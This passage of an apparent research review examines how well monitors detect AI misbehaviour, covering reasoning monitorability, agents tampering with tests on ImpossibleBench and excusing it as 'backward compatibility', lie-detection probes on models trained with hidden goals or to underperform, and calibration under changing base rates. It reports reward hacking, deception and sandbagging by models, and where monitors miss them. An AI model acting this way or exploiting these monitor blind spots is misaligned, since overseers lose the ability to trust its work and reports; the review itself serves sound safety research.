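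In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either of them, according to a language-model judge that agreed with human labels about 95% of the time on this task. The model couldn't reach the answer without the reasoning, which rules out a common explanation for such omissions, that the model had already settled on an answer and wrote the reasoning to justify it.

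The attributes might still have affected the answer after the model finished reasoning. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without an attribute, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and only then revealed the attribute. Revealing the patient's sex this late had about 7% of its full effect, and revealing the thyroxine entry had about 14%. Both attributes therefore worked mostly by changing the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2.

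These results are worrying for biases that tilt a difficult decision, but we can infer less from them about elaborate sabotage. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough. They didn't test that level, though, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. Their score also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that named every attribute as influential would get full marks.

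### Shortcuts that need no reasoning

*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave models cues and tested whether a monitor could detect the cues' influence. It found lower monitorability when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps in between, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. A hint that the answer is C, for example, can change the model's choice without giving it anything to work out.

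The hardest tasks may be the least transparent. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning that a hint had influenced its answer. They scored each monitored model by multiplying the monitor's recall by one minus the monitor's false-positive rate. The scores fell as logic puzzles got bigger, and they were lower for very hard science questions than for easier ones. Both monitored models were small, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

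Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models could work out the easier answers in writing, but used the hint without saying so when a question was too hard for them. If so, their results don't contradict those of Emmons and colleagues, who looked only at questions that the models got right. A model has to write out its steps when a task is hard but manageable, but if the task is too hard, the model may be left with only a shortcut, which may not require any steps.

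### Longer transcripts

Hard tasks usually take longer, so the monitor has more to read. *StepShield* (2026) measured how often four detectors intervened early when an agent went rogue. A language-model judge's early-intervention rate was 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 for 9 to 14 steps and 0.47 for 15 to 20 steps. The other three detectors' rates fell too. The judge's overall rate was highest, at 0.59, when it saw the current step and the five before it. The rate was 0.52 when it saw only the current step and 0.55 when it also saw all the preceding steps.

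Longer transcripts hurt some monitors but not others. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, had seven language models check whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. The models compared two runs of the same request, using an explicit rule. Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, as the transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64. Two models lost up to 39 percentage points and ended up barely better than guessing. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that didn't match any individual model, and the results on short transcripts didn't predict which two would fail.

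### Work the monitor cannot check

A monitor that can't do a task itself may not be able to tell whether the model did it properly. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 very hard physics questions, and asked eight monitors to look for errors in the reasoning. The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best two scored 0.844 and 0.795, and none of the others scored above 0.644.

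Giving the monitors the correct answer raised the average to 0.796, mostly because they could then see when a solution's final answer was wrong. It didn't help them catch more of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. These solutions resemble successful cheating, where the result looks right but the process was wrong. Most of their errors didn't affect the argument for the answer, though, so missing them would usually have done little harm.

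In a further experiment, the researchers told seven of the monitors that a flawed solution's wrong answer was the known correct one. The share of flawed solutions these monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and well below the share they flagged when given no answer. A benchmark that supplies an answer key can therefore overstate how well a monitor will do in deployment, where nobody has a key for the hardest work.

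Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found a similar drop for cheating on coding tasks. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, used as monitors, caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on self-contained programming problems. When the task was to fix a bug in a large software project, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% of the cheats and Opus caught 57% to 65%.

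In one of the missed cheats, the agent had been asked to stop a program from using outdated setting names. An altered test required the program to prefer the old name, so the agent made it do that and called the change "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the excuse. Longer transcripts, unfamiliar code and more plausible excuses could all have lowered recall on the larger projects, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Both monitors are from 2025, so current models may do better.

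### Honest failures that resemble cheating

Hard tasks can also raise the false-positive rate, because an honest agent that keeps failing may behave much like one that is about to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) used a model's activations to measure how badly its task was going. The measure was built from stories about everyday tasks, with no examples of cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test on ImpossibleBench.

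However, 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which the other runs cheated, so a monitor that raised an alarm at that level would have a false-positive rate of about 73% on these impossible tasks. The rise within a run separated the two kinds of run better than the level did, with an AUROC of 0.77. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat.

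After Qwen tampered with the tests, the measure fell nearly to its level on solvable tasks, while in honest runs it stayed high until the end. A monitor that read only the last few turns would therefore rank the honest runs as more suspicious than the runs with tampering.

An agent's actions can be just as ambiguous. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks from large software projects and looked for attempts to find the official fix instead of writing one. Gui counted browsing a project's full history as honest, since engineers do this routinely, but not searching specifically for later changes. The most severe category included listing the software installed on the machine. Yet one task was to repair a faulty link to a software library, and an engineer might well start by checking what was installed.

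Human reviewers face the same problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) told its 25 auditors that sabotage had to be deliberate and that reasonable errors didn't count if the main conclusion still held.

### How difficulty changes the base rate

On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the self-contained problems and 76% of the bugs in large projects, when Zhong and colleagues had changed one expected result in each. Combining these rates with the monitors' recall gives a rough idea of the effect on missed cheats. In 100 runs, the monitors would miss fewer than one cheat on the self-contained problems and between 27 and 44 on the large projects. (The recall figures pool cheats by several models, so they may not be right for GPT-5.)

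Such high cheating rates come from tasks designed to make honest success impossible, and they can change greatly with the options an agent has. When GPT-5 could stop and report a faulty task, its cheating rate on another version of the large-project tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Letting models submit repeatedly after failed tests raised the average rate across all models tested on that version from 33% to 38%.

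Two other experiments varied task difficulty more directly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play three puzzle games at five difficulty levels, with ways to cheat such as a hidden file containing the solution. For most models and games, cheating increased steadily with difficulty. Gui found that attempts to recover the official fix were rare on the easier tasks and concentrated on the hardest ones.

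Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found some causal evidence that failure leads to cheating. Qwen cheated in 97% of runs on one impossible task. The rate fell to 39% when the researchers weakened the activation pattern associated with a task going badly. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating, though. On ImpossibleBench's large-project tasks, models cheated more often when the original version of the task was easier. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower cheating rates on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval ones. Both papers suggest that a harder task can also be harder to cheat on, because the agent may need to understand the code before it can fake a solution. In the puzzle games, a harder puzzle did not make it harder to open a file with the solution. How often models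 cheat may therefore depend on how hard it is to solve the task honestly compared with how hard it is to cheat.

The base rate of cheating also varies with the kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as cheating. The rate was 82.5% for one family of tasks and 16.3% for another, so an operator can't assume that a base rate measured on one kind of task will hold for another.

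### When the share of hard tasks grows

Suppose a company's agents do easy and hard tasks, and its monitor has these invented results. Each group's precision follows from the other three rates.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 16.9% |

The monitor performs much worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, but its flags on hard tasks are twice as likely to be correct because cheating is 20 times as common there.

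The company tests the monitor when 10% of tasks are hard. Customers then start to trust the agents with more difficult work, and the share rises to 50%. Nothing changes within either group. For 100,000 runs, the totals are:

| | 10% hard | 50% hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad runs | 290 | 1,050 |
| Bad runs flagged | 181 | 545 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 1,389 | 2,950 |
| Base rate | 0.29% | 1.05% |
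| Recall | 62% | 52% |
| False-positive rate | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Precision | 11.5% | 15.6% |

Missed bad runs rise from 109 to 505, recall falls, and the false-positive rate roughly doubles, even though the monitor and its threshold are the same.

If an analyst updates only the base rate, to 1.05%, and keeps the recall and false-positive rate from the test, the forecast precision is 32%, about twice the true figure. If the analyst instead updates only the recall and false-positive rate, the forecast is 4.8%, less than a third of the true figure. The original precision of 11.5% is closer to the true figure than either forecast. Both forecasts are also impossible for these two groups, because overall precision must lie between the 8.3% for easy tasks and the 16.9% for hard ones.

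The company can avoid this by measuring all three rates separately for each group and recombining them for the new mix of tasks. As in the previous section, it should weight each group's recall by that group's share of the bad runs. It should weight the false-positive rates by share of the harmless runs. Hard tasks are 50% of the new mix but account for 95% of the bad runs, so overall recall is close to the hard-task figure. They account for about half of the harmless runs, so the overall false-positive rate is about midway between the two groups' rates.

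The company also needs a way to sort runs by difficulty that cheating doesn't affect. An agent that tampers with the tests early will have few failed attempts, so sorting by failed attempts would count its task as easy and make cheating look more common on easy tasks than it is. A measure fixed before the agent starts would be safer, such as how often earlier models failed at similar tasks without cheating.

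## How the monitored model's knowledge and certainty affect detection

Suppose someone asks a model to name the national animal of Greenland, and it answers "Arctic fox" instead of "polar bear". It might be guessing, or it might have learned the wrong answer in training. Or it might know the right answer but make a mistake this time, or lie. A monitor that looks for false statements gets the same two words in all four cases but may need different evidence to detect each.

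These cases differ in whether the model knows the fact and how certain it is of the answer it gives. The combination is called the uncertainty regime.

| | Certain of its answer | Uncertain of its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the fact | A lie, or a confident slip | An honest error on something the model usually gets right |
| Does not know the fact | A confident false belief | A guess |

Certainty here concerns the answer the model gives, which may not be what it believes. Researchers usually measure it by the probability the model assigns to its answer, or by how often it gives the same answer when asked again. A model that tells the same lie every time looks certain on both measures. (How confident a monitor is in its own verdict is a separate matter.)

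Detectors of false statements use four main signals, and none is reliably present in all four cases.

| Signal | Guess | Honest error | Confident false belief | Lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread across repeated answers | Yes | Yes, if the model wavers | No | No, if the model sticks to its story |
| Internal activations | Yes | Often | Weak | Possibly, if the model represents its statement as false |
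| Written reasoning | If the model writes down its doubts | Sometimes | No | If the model writes down what it believes |
| Outside evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a source covers the claim |

Outside evidence can show that a statement is false, but not whether the model was lying. It also helps little when a model denies having a hidden goal, because there is no reference to check the denial against.

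### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models this way. They asked each trivia question six times, and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as not knowing it if it was never right. Then they asked the known questions again with different text in front, such as an instruction to be accurate, and the models got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. In the Greenland example, which is real, Llama-3.1-8B answered "polar bear" at first and "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful answers.

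To check that the models knew these answers, the researchers adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The adjustment adds no facts, so the difference supports the division into known and unknown questions, although most errors in both groups remained.

They then measured certainty in three ways and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Methods that filter out uncertain answers did well across all errors but much worse on these confident ones. The performance of filtering with a probe dropped far less.

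Training a model to follow instructions may make it more confident in its errors. When the basic Mistral model answered a question wrong despite knowing the answer, it assigned its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.5 about 20% of the time. The instruction-trained version assigned a probability of at least 0.9 about 20% of the time.

### Why repeated errors are hard to detect

Semantic entropy is a common measure of the spread across repeated answers. A detector samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates

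entropy = − sum over meanings of (share of answers × ln of that share)

The entropy is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing, and 0.69 if five are "polar bear" and five are "Arctic fox". Because the detector flags high entropy, it misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error repeated if all 15 matched the model's main answer in meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

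| Detector | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing because a model varies some of its correct answers, so an error it repeats looks more trustworthy than those answers. A second model helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

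Part of the result for semantic entropy is circular, since Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by repetition and then tested a detector that measures repetition. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *The Detectability Gap*. Their detector measured disagreement among three answers, and its AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 higher on varying errors than on repeated ones. When they kept the same groups but measured variation in the words or the overall meaning of the full responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. Detection was still better on varying errors for all four models on all three datasets. The probes in the table don't use repetition, so circularity can't explain why they do worse on repeated errors.

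Repeated errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's best systems.

Letting a model admit ignorance has a similar effect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors that no rewording of the question corrected. When the instructions asked only for an answer, these made up 36% of the responses that weren't correct, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of them on average. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", most of these errors became admissions of ignorance, the share fell to 4%, and the detectors missed 50% of those that remained. The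 seven detectors differed widely, so both averages are imprecise, but the increase makes sense because the errors that disappeared were the ones the model had doubts about.

### Which detectors work on which benchmarks

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on five sets of questions and introduces one that removes influential words from the question. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions a record label that fits both musicians and a band that rules out Clapton, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the label. If the detector removes the label and the model switches to Stewart, the original answer was probably wrong.

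The table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. In ScientistQA, the model picks which of two scientists fits a description. The first ScientistQA column covers only questions where the model had shown that it knew the relevant facts. TriviaQA is a trivia quiz, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
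| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Aiersilan-style (internal states) | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA (internal states) | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| ICR Probe (internal states) | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.837 |
| SelfCheckGPT (uncertainty) | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| SeSE (uncertainty) | 0.560 | 0.552 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.749 |
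| Semantic entropy (uncertainty) | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck (outside evidence) | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

No family of detectors leads on every benchmark. MiniCheck is best on ScientistQA, where it had the scientists' full profiles, but it is close to guessing on GSM8K and DROP. Another version of MiniCheck scored 0.558 on GSM8K and 0.604 on DROP. Word removal leads on TriviaQA and DROP, and a detector that uses internal states leads on GSM8K.

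Tong and colleagues attribute this to the mix of errors in each benchmark. On the ScientistQA questions where the model knew the facts, they classed 57% of errors as caused by something misleading in the question, the kind of error word removal should detect. On the full benchmark, that share was 35%, and word removal also had a lower AUROC.

TriviaQA doesn't fit this explanation. About 48% of the errors on it were confident false beliefs, for which Tong and colleagues recommend outside evidence, and only 11% came from misleading wording. Yet word removal outscored MiniCheck, 0.949 to 0.823. Word removal also compares the model's answer with a rival answer, which might help with any kind of error. The mix of errors explains only some of the rankings.

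### When a false statement is a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may produce the sentence by reflex, without any belief about the sky. Only the first case is a lie. If the test labels all three as lies, a perfect lie detector will get a poor score.

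In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model assumes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

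Cooney and colleagues checked the models' beliefs mainly through their written reasoning, and discarded answers where the reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. A model might have learned to write such reasoning without believing it, so they also tested some of the models on new tasks that involved the belief indirectly. For example, they asked for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models trained on beliefs about gender acted on those beliefs in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Models trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

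The researchers tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, is trained on the activations of models told to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe uses a model's activations as it answers whether it just lied. The third detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table compares median results on lies that models were prompted to tell and lies that came from training. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

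| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that recall was only 4 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The Apollo probe still ranked many lies above honest answers (its AUROC was 0.75), so part of the failure came from the threshold. The researchers had set that threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

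The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already at or near chance on an ordinary Qwen model prompted to keep the user's gender secret, so training wasn't the only cause of the drop. They seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

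Probes can fail on a new kind of lie if they have learned to detect something that merely accompanied lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, and many strongly tracked whether the model was following instructions or how likely its response was.

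A language-model judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This figure overstates the judge's ability because the test contained only lies that the reasoning had revealed. The test would have excluded a model that lied without writing down what it believed, and the judge would probably have missed it. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for the Apollo probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, where a judge was the strongest detector overall but could not detect a set of lies that depended on what the model knew.

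This problem is hard to avoid because verifying that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build tests from lies they can already detect in some way.

### The threshold correction

Cooney and colleagues also found a problem with the Apollo probe's best-known result, a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe scores each token in an answer and averages the scores, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The published code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the answers.

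Correcting the threshold reduced the same probe's recall on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The old threshold must have been too low, so it probably flagged more than 1% of harmless answers. Pooling gives long answers more weight because they contain more tokens, so the threshold could end up too low if short harmless answers tend to score higher.

### Why the FIBS probes did better

The probes in *Telling FIBS* seem to do much better on the institute's own models. They were trained on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. The paper also tests whether the probes can detect falsehoods that depend on what a particular model believes.

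In one test, researchers asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each, kept the questions a model always answered the same way, and treated that answer as its belief. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and, after the model replied, asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. They used probes on the model's activations to judge whether "yes" would be a lie. On all but the smallest models, the most complex probe flagged 53% to 97% of the answers that the hint had changed, with a false-positive rate of at most 7%. Simpler probes flagged at most 42% when the model's reasoning was removed. This is good evidence that activations show when a hint has changed an answer, but weaker evidence about lying, because a model can accept a hint and honestly change its mind.

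The researchers also tested the probe on the Qwen 3.6 versions of all seven of the institute's hidden behaviours. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two probes differ in several ways:

- The FIBS probe uses six layers of the model and every token of the last exchange, while the Did-You-Lie probe uses one layer and one token.
- FIBS covers 28 kinds of material, while the Did-You-Lie probe learned from answers about which country a city is in.
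- The FIBS researchers used different questions and only one of the institute's two base models.

Single-layer probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex design therefore accounts for about half of the gap when compared with the best layer, and all of it when compared with the worst.

Both studies kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden behaviour. The 0.94 comes from a test that left this reasoning in the probe's input. Another test removed the reasoning and used different honest answers for comparison, and the median for the same seven models was 0.90.

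The choice of measure matters more, and much of the contrast between the two papers comes from one emphasising AUROC and the other balanced accuracy. With the reasoning removed, the probe had a median recall of only 40% at a 2% false-positive rate over eight models, the institute's seven and one that the researchers trained themselves. This was little better than asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which gave a median recall of 39%. The probe's result is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of the Did-You-Lie probe, though the comparison is rough because the questions and thresholds differ.

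The eighth model provides the best evidence that the probe can detect more than suspicious text. This model has a hidden goal of recommending a fictional company called Bird Labs when the system prompt says that the user is a business customer, but not when it says that the user is on the free tier. The model denies the goal in both cases, so its denial is a lie only to business customers. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of the true denials.

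Another test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. However, the researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well detection works on the answers in between.

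### What an average hides

A detector's average score can be higher on one model than on another even if it does no better on any type of error. Darshan and colleagues' disagreement detector had an AUROC of 0.51 on repeated TriviaQA errors by both LLaDA and Dream, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On varying errors, it did better on LLaDA than on Dream (0.96 compared with 0.88). But 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated, compared with 30% of Dream's. Weighting the AUROCs by these shares gives 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream, so the detector appears to work much better on Dream.

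An average can also lead an operator to choose the wrong detector. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 false statements, two detectors have the same false-positive rate. One measures the spread across repeated answers, and the other is a probe.

| | False statements | Caught by answer spread | Caught by probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 800 | 680 (85%) | 480 (60%) |
| Confident false beliefs | 160 | 8 (5%) | 48 (30%) |
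| Lies | 40 | 2 (5%) | 24 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 552 (55%) |

The answer-spread detector has the higher overall recall because most of the false statements are guesses. Suppose the developer trains the model to say "I don't know" more often, and the number of guesses falls from 800 to 200. The answer-spread detector then catches 180 of the remaining 400 false statements (45%) and the probe catches 192 (48%), so the probe now has slightly higher overall recall, although neither detector has changed. An operator who mainly wants to catch lies would do better with the probe both before and after the training, since it catches 24 of the 40 lies and the answer-spread detector catches 2.

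## What a monitor's score means when the base rate changes

Many monitors give each case a score between 0 and 1. If a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the case is bad, an operator can use the scores to decide which sessions to review first and whether a check is worth doing. But scores that match the actual chances on a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases can be hundreds of times too high in deployment.

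### Measuring calibration

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it scores 0.7 are bad. Testers check this with a reliability diagram. They sort labelled cases into bins by score, then plot the share of bad cases in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and three bins.

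| Scores in bin | Cases | Average score | Share truly bad | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 85% | 0.10 |

This monitor is overconfident because its extreme scores are more extreme than the observed rates. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the share of cases in each bin: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08.

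*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) and many later papers instead plot how often a verdict is correct against the model's confidence in it, which is the probability the model gives to the verdict it chose. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both mean a confidence of 0.95, but in opposite verdicts.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, where a bad outcome counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If the monitor gives a case a score of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the case is bad and 0.9025 if it is harmless. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also improves when a monitor better separates bad cases from harmless ones.

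Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can both make a useless monitor look excellent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't distinguish bad cases from good ones. If 1 session in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that scores every session 0.0001 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.0001.

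*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows the same problem in a real prompt injection detector, Prompt-Guard-2. On 60 documents with harmful injected instructions and 778 harmless ones, the detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062, which looks fine. But its scores on the 60 attacks averaged only 0.093, when they should have been close to 1. Biswas proves that m confident misses among N cases can add at most m / N to the ECE, so their effect on it shrinks toward zero as attacks become rarer.

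The 0.907 that Biswas calls a calibration error mostly reflects poor detection. A monitor that gave every case a score of 7.2%, the base rate in this test, would be perfectly calibrated, but its score on each attack would be 0.928 short of 1. Still, reporting bad and harmless cases separately is a good idea, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this with Brier scores for faulty and clean runs by AI agents.

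### Good ranking, bad probabilities

A monitor can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer replaced every score with its square, AUROC would stay the same, but a score of 0.7 would become 0.49.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine trained classifiers and found that most were overconfident. WildGuard, for example, had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Newer work has found similar gaps. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a monitor's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, these models had a high AUROC, but their best ECE was 20.6%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence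 was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's, which had an average ECE of 8.75%.

Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly, they can reduce training loss further just by becoming more confident. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a single number chosen on labelled data. A number above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5 without changing the order of the scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), temperature scaling cut a non-reasoning monitor's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

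Some monitors produce scores too coarse for any adjustment to help much. The same paper tested a monitor that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the false-positive rate was capped at 1%, the monitor kept only about 10% of its recall. One judge in *trajectory-judge* used four confidence values and gave 0.90 in 89% of cases.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

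Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set. Of every 100 test cases it scores at 0.95, 95 are bad and 5 are harmless. In deployment, where 1 case in 10,000 is bad, there are 9,999 harmless cases for every bad one. For the same 95 bad cases, there are now 5 × 9,999 = 49,995 harmless ones with that score. The share of cases scored at 0.95 that are bad is therefore 95 / 50,090, or about 0.2%.

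The general formula uses the same odds calculation as for a flag, but with the likelihood ratio of a particular score s:

odds = base-rate odds × (share of bad cases that score s / share of harmless cases that score s)

Label shift is a change in the base rate while the bad cases and the harmless cases each keep the same make-up. The fraction in brackets then stays the same, and dividing the equation for deployment by the equation for the test set removes it:

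new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1 in 10,000, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9,999. The new odds are therefore 19 / 9,999 = 0.0019, which is again a probability of about 0.2%. The table shows the formula's results for other scores from a monitor calibrated at a 50% base rate.

| Score | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
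| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If a monitor's scores are calibrated on equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, then at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 a case must score 0.9999 to be as likely bad as harmless. Testers would struggle to verify a score that high, because among 1,000 test cases that score 0.9999, they should expect 0.1 harmless ones if the score is right and one if the right score is 0.999.

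Temperature scaling can't make this correction. It leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, when the score should fall to the new base rate.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores either, so AUROC stays the same. An operator who sets the threshold from a false-alarm budget can skip the correction, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities needs it.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the formula as well known and test how much it helps. They trained networks on balanced data and applied them to data with different base rates. On artificial data with a base rate of 10%, the formula raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. On diabetes data with a base rate of 20%, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%.

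### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

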